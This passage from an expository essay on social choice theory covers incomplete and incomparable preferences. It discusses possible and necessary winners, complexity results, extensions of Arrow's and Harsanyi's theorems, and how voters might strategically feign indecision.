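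The answer depends on the voting rule as well as the ballots. If only first places counted, c would have 3 votes and a could have at most 3, so c would certainly win or tie. Without b in the race, a and c would tie, with three voters preferring each. Borda favours a because c's supporters put c only one place above a, while some of the others put a two places above c, with b in between.

Konczak and Lang proposed a quick test based on each option's highest and lowest possible scores. They argued that an option is a necessary winner exactly when its lowest score is at least as high as every rival's highest, and a possible winner exactly when its highest score is at least as high as every rival's lowest. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, point out a subtle mistake in the proofs.

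A small election shows how the test for possible winners can fail. Four people have voted, all with c last. Two put a first and two put b first, so a and b have 6 points each and c has none. Three more people haven't voted yet. If all three put c first, c reaches 6, which equals the lowest possible total for both a and b, so c passes the test. But each of those ballots must also put a or b second, which adds 3 points between them. One of the two therefore ends up with at least 8, and c can't win.

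The test for necessary winners has the less serious fault of missing some of them, though any it finds are correct. It compares an option's worst case with a rival's best case, and the two may be impossible together. Comparing the option with one rival at a time fixes this and is still fast.

There is no such easy fix for possible winners. Xia and Conitzer worked out how hard both questions are for many voting rules when the number of options can grow without limit. "Hard" in the table means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

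| Voting rule | Is this option certain to win? | Could this option win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | Easy | Easy |
| Veto (fewest last places) | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Easy | Hard |
| Maximin (best result in its worst head-to-head contest) | Easy | Hard |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | Hard | Hard |
| Single transferable vote (eliminate the weakest in turn) | Hard | Hard |

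For Borda, the second question is hard even if no ballot leaves more than four pairs of options open. According to *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023), plurality and veto are the only exceptions among "pure" scoring rules, a large class of rules that award points by rank. Under some rules, though, the question is easy again for the ballots described in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020), on which a voter sorts the options into ranked groups and leaves each group unordered, as the two undecided voters did with a and b.

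These results describe the worst cases, and a survey with three options does not have this problem. With any fixed number of options and equally weighted votes, a computer can in principle check all the completions in reasonable time. However, the standard bound on the number of cases, (n + 1) raised to the power m! for n voters and m options, grows very quickly as options are added. It is 117,649 for six voters and three options, but has 241 digits for a hundred voters and five options.

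### When there is nothing to fill in

Konczak and Lang distinguish between a voter who has a complete preference that the organiser only partly knows and a voter who refuses to compare some of the options. They think their method is better suited to the first case. It also suits the diner who has tasted neither dish. But if a voter finds a and b incomparable, as Raz's graduate finds her two careers, no completion is her true ranking.

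Filling in the missing preferences makes little difference when every completion has the same winner. But suppose one voter prefers a, another prefers b, and a third says she can't compare them. Every completion gives the third voter a preference, and so produces a winner by two votes to one. This makes it look as if she holds the deciding vote and should be asked again, though she has already answered. The result that best fits the three answers is that the group has no preference either, and no completion allows for it.

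*Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2010) therefore uses one symbol for "incomparable" and another for "unknown". Somebody might find a biography and a novel incomparable because she judges them by different standards. Relations are unknown when a voter hasn't finished her ballot or wants to keep part of it private. In the paper, completing a ballot can turn an unknown relation into a preference either way, a tie or incomparability.

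Sometimes the rest of the ballot narrows this down. Suppose a voter prefers a to b, finds b and c incomparable, and hasn't compared a with c. She can't think c is at least as good as a, because she would then prefer c to b. So she either prefers a to c or finds them incomparable.

An organiser who uses such ballots needs a voting rule that accepts incomparability, which Borda in its usual form does not. Pini and colleagues give the Pareto rule as one example. It ranks one option above another if at least one voter prefers it and every other voter either prefers it or thinks the two equal. The winners are the options that no other option beats. In the election with six voters, a and c always win because voters disagree about them, and whether b wins depends on what the two undecided voters meant.

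| What the two voters meant | Group's view of a and b | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are equally good | a is better | a, c |
| a and b are incomparable | Unranked | a, b, c |
| They have a view the organiser doesn't know | a is better, or unranked | a and c for certain, b possibly |

The same ballots give three different results. The rule in the earlier holiday example, which counted incomparability as indifference, would have eliminated b in the second row as well. The Pareto rule is much less decisive than Borda, which picked a single winner.

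Pini and colleagues found that even approximating the set of possible winners is hard under single transferable vote. The sets of possible and necessary winners are both easy to find if the rule has certain properties, chiefly independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that its comparison of two options depends only on how voters compare those two. The Pareto rule has this property, but Borda doesn't, because where voters rank b can decide whether a beats c.

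### Arrow's theorem with gaps

Independence is also one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* introduces the problem as finding a procedure that turns individual preferences into a group ordering from better to worse. Kenneth Arrow wanted the procedure to accept any set of individual rankings, to satisfy independence, and to rank x above y whenever everybody does. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's, meets these conditions.

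Arrow assumed that both the voters and the group have complete rankings. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) kept this assumption for the voters but let the group leave some pairs of options unranked. Instead of a dictator, there is then what Weymark calls an oligarchy, a set of voters who get their way when they all agree. Each member can also stop the group from ranking an option above or level with one she prefers. If two members disagree about a pair, the group leaves it unranked.

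The proof starts from the smallest set of voters who always get their way when they agree. Such a set exists because the voters always get their way when all of them agree. Suppose this set consists of Dora and Emil, who disagree about x and y, and that there is a third option, w.

- Dora ranks them x, w, y.
- Emil ranks them y, x, w.
- Everybody else ranks them w, y, x.

Dora and Emil both prefer x to w, so the group does too. If the group also ranked y at least as high as x, it would have to rank y above w. But only Emil prefers y to w, and under Arrow's conditions, anyone who prevails alone against everybody else on one pair prevails on every pair. Emil alone would then be a smaller set that always gets its way, which contradicts the starting point. So Dora can block y, and by the same argument Emil can block x.

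An oligarchy can have a single member, who is then a dictator. If the procedure has to treat everyone alike, the oligarchy must include everybody. A slightly stronger condition on unanimity then leaves only the Pareto rule, which is fair but settles very little. If six voters each ranked two options at random, they would all agree only about 3% of the time. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and having a nearly complete group preference.

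Allan Gibbard had already found a similar oligarchy for groups that call every such disagreement a tie. Those ties aren't transitive, so they don't mean that the options are equally good in the ordinary sense. Weymark notes that if no voter is indifferent, the unbeaten options are the same whether the group calls its disagreements ties or leaves the options unranked.

In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues let the voters leave options unranked as well. The Pareto rule still meets Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. But they prove that some voter must have a veto if the group's best options are all tied with one another, or if its worst ones are. They call this voter a "weak dictator". If she prefers one option to another, the group must either rank the two as she does or leave them unranked.

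In their proof, Pini and colleagues look for the voter whose ballot changes option b's place in the group's order. They start with b at the bottom of every ballot, and therefore at the bottom of the group's order, and then move it to the top of one ballot after another. Option b can never be in the middle of the group's order. If the group ranked it between two other options, every voter could rank the lower of those two above the higher without moving b, and the group's order would then contradict their unanimous view. So b must jump from the bottom to the top when one particular voter moves it. Pini and colleagues show that this voter has a veto over every pair that doesn't include b, and that repeating the procedure with another option leads to the same voter.

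The term "weak dictator" sounds worse than what it describes. Under the Pareto rule every voter is a weak dictator, and the danger is stalemate rather than tyranny. A group can escape the theorem only if it is allowed to be undecided about which option is best, not just about the middling ones. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) gives a much simpler proof of a version of the result and describes the focus on orders with a best or worst option as somewhat arbitrary.

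*Classification aggregation* (2026) proves a general result that, roughly, a procedure that hardly ever breaks Arrow's conditions must closely resemble one that never does. This limits how much a group can gain by breaking the conditions only occasionally. The paper extends the result to groups that may leave options unranked even though their voters rank everything. But "hardly ever" is an extremely demanding requirement here, because the relationship between how often a procedure breaks the conditions and how much it differs from one that never does involves a tower of exponentials. In an earlier theorem of this kind for complete rankings, the relationship was simply proportional. A real committee could probably break the conditions often enough that the result would not apply to it.

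### Groups that decide more, or less, than their members

Results are more encouraging when people also have preferences about risk. In 1955, John Harsanyi showed that if each person and the group compare lotteries by expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends this result to people with gaps in their preferences. It represents each person by a set of utility functions, much like Levi's several permissible rankings. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in her set agrees.

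The group then also has a set of utility functions. Given a technical condition, each is a weighted sum of one function from every member's set. Suppose Lea and Max, whose utilities are weighted equally, are choosing between two plans, P and Q. Lea's utilities are 1 for P and 0 for Q. Max is torn between two ways of weighing his reasons. One gives 0 to P and 3 to Q, and the other gives 3 to P and 0 to Q. His set also includes every mixture of the two.

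| Function the group uses for Max | P | Q | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Second | 4 | 0 | P |
| Halfway between them | 2.5 | 1.5 | P |
| All of them | 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 | Neither |

Every row is consistent with respecting unanimous preferences, so a group can be more decisive than its members. It can also be less decisive. If Lea firmly wanted P and Max firmly wanted Q, and nobody had settled how much weight to give each of them, the group would be undecided even though neither of them was.

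Anyone who takes Max's indecision seriously should worry about the group's freedom to choose a row. Unanimity protects the preferences he has, but where he has none, the group can choose one for him however it likes. Danan and colleagues report that a further independence condition would prevent this by making the group use every function in each member's set, so that it inherits all of its members' indecision. It is an open problem whether a weaker condition would let the group narrow those sets while keeping people's weights separate from their utilities.

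The mathematics is the same for both kinds of gap that Konczak and Lang distinguish, but the justification for choosing a function differs. If Max has a preference that researchers haven't measured, the halfway function gives an estimate that new data could correct, but if he is torn, he has no preference to estimate.

### The weight of an incomplete ballot

A group also has to decide how much an incomplete ballot counts. In the election with six voters, a complete ballot contains three comparisons, but each undecided voter's ballot contains only two, a over c and b over c. If the organiser counts head-to-head comparisons instead of Borda points, how he weights the ballots determines whether a or c wins their contest.

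| Weighting | For a over c | For c over a | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts 1 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Every voter has 1 vote, split among her comparisons | 1.33 | 1 | a |
| A ballot counts in proportion to how much of it she filled in | 2.33 | 3 | c |

The argument for the second row is that it gives every voter the same total influence. But it counts each of the two undecided voters' comparisons 1.5 times as much as anyone else's, even though they are no surer that a is better than c than the others are of their own comparisons. The third row makes sense if people who leave gaps know less about the options, but it would be unfair to someone who is torn because they understand both options very well. Counting every comparison equally seems the most natural default, since a voter's indecision about a and b then has no effect on the contest between a and c.

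### Pretending to be undecided

The weights also affect whether voters have reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose c's three supporters prefer a to b but claim that they can't compare them. If each voter has one vote to split, each of their remaining comparisons counts for a half instead of a third, and c beats a by 1.5 to 1.33. If ballots with more comparisons count for more, the same claim makes them lose the contest, which they would have won by being honest.

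The same trick can work under Borda scoring. An organiser who wants to record incomparability as voters report it might give an option one point for every option a voter places below it, and nothing for a pair she leaves unranked. With honest ballots, a beats c by 7 to 6. If c's three supporters leave a and b unranked relative to each other, a loses three points and c wins by 6 to 4. c would still win if only two of them did so. The rule that most faithfully records what undecided voters say is therefore also easy to exploit.

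Another method is to choose the option that trails the winner by the fewest points in its own worst completion. With honest ballots this is a, which wins every completion. After the trick, a could end up 4 points behind b, and b could end up 6 behind a, but c can never be more than 3 behind, so the method picks c. Yet c never wins outright, and its best result is a three-way tie. Lang notes in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that this method may choose an option that isn't even a possible winner.

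The table shows six other treatments applied to the same election. The second column gives a cause of indecision that would justify each treatment, and the last two columns compare honest ballots with ballots on which c's supporters pretend.

| What the organiser does with a gap | Cause that would justify it | Honest result | After the pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the whole ballot | Lack of information | c | a |
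| Splits the points | Equality | a | a |
| Fills it with a predicted preference | A preference he hasn't learned | a | Depends on the prediction |
| Gives fuller ballots more weight | Lack of information | c | a |
| Tosses a coin | Equality, or a wish not to decide | a | a 60%, b 29%, c 10% |
| Returns all unbeaten options | Incomparability or conflict | a, c | a, b, c |

(The fourth and sixth rows use head-to-head comparisons and the others use Borda points. Lots settle any ties in the fifth.)

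Ignoring incomplete ballots and giving fuller ones more weight both discourage voters from pretending to be undecided, but they encourage undecided voters to pretend to have a preference. Under either treatment, c wins because the two undecided voters, who both ranked it last, admitted that they couldn't order a and b. If they know this, they will invent an order, and the organiser will be forcing a choice without realising it. Lack of information would in any case only justify ignoring the comparison a voter didn't make, and these two knew enough to put c last.

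Splitting points can let a voter gain by misreporting her preferences, even though it looks safe in the table. Suppose four options are ranked, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place. One voter ranks them b, a, c, d, and another c, d, b, a. A third truly ranks them a, d, b, c, and if she says so, a and b tie on 5 points. If she pretends that b and c are equal, each gets half a point from her and finishes on 4.5, so a wins outright. No strict ranking could have made a the outright winner, since she would have had to give at least one point to b or c.

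Predicting missing preferences gives voters a reason to leave gaps if they expect the prediction to suit them better than the truth. Voters who know that a model will use their other answers to make the prediction may also distort those answers. With a coin toss, leaving gaps gives c's supporters about a one in ten chance of electing c, where they had none, but it also helps b, their last choice, so they might not think it worthwhile.

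The last row uses a majority rule from Pini and colleagues' work on Arrow's theorem. One option beats another if the voters who prefer it outnumber everyone who prefers the other or can't compare them. (In some elections this rule produces cycles, so it needs ballots that are not too varied.) An undecided voter therefore has the same power to block a ranking as an opponent. If an unranked pair means that nothing changes, people who want to keep things as they are may be tempted to report indecision. In this election, doing so would only let c's supporters add b to the list, giving whoever picks from it one more alternative to c.

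The table has no row for two causes of indecision. If both options are so good that a voter hates to give up either, the organiser could let her award full points to both. If neither is good enough, she needs a way to reject both, because under every row she counts as content to let one of them win.

No treatment removes the incentives altogether. Pini and colleagues extend a classic theorem about tactical voting to incomplete ballots. With three or more options, if every option can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, then some voter always has at least one of her favourites among the winners. But a voter needs to know roughly how the others will vote to gain from a false gap. Members of a six-person hospital committee might know that, but thousands of strangers answering an online survey about kidney patients almost certainly wouldn't, and they would be more likely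 to press "undecided" to save time.
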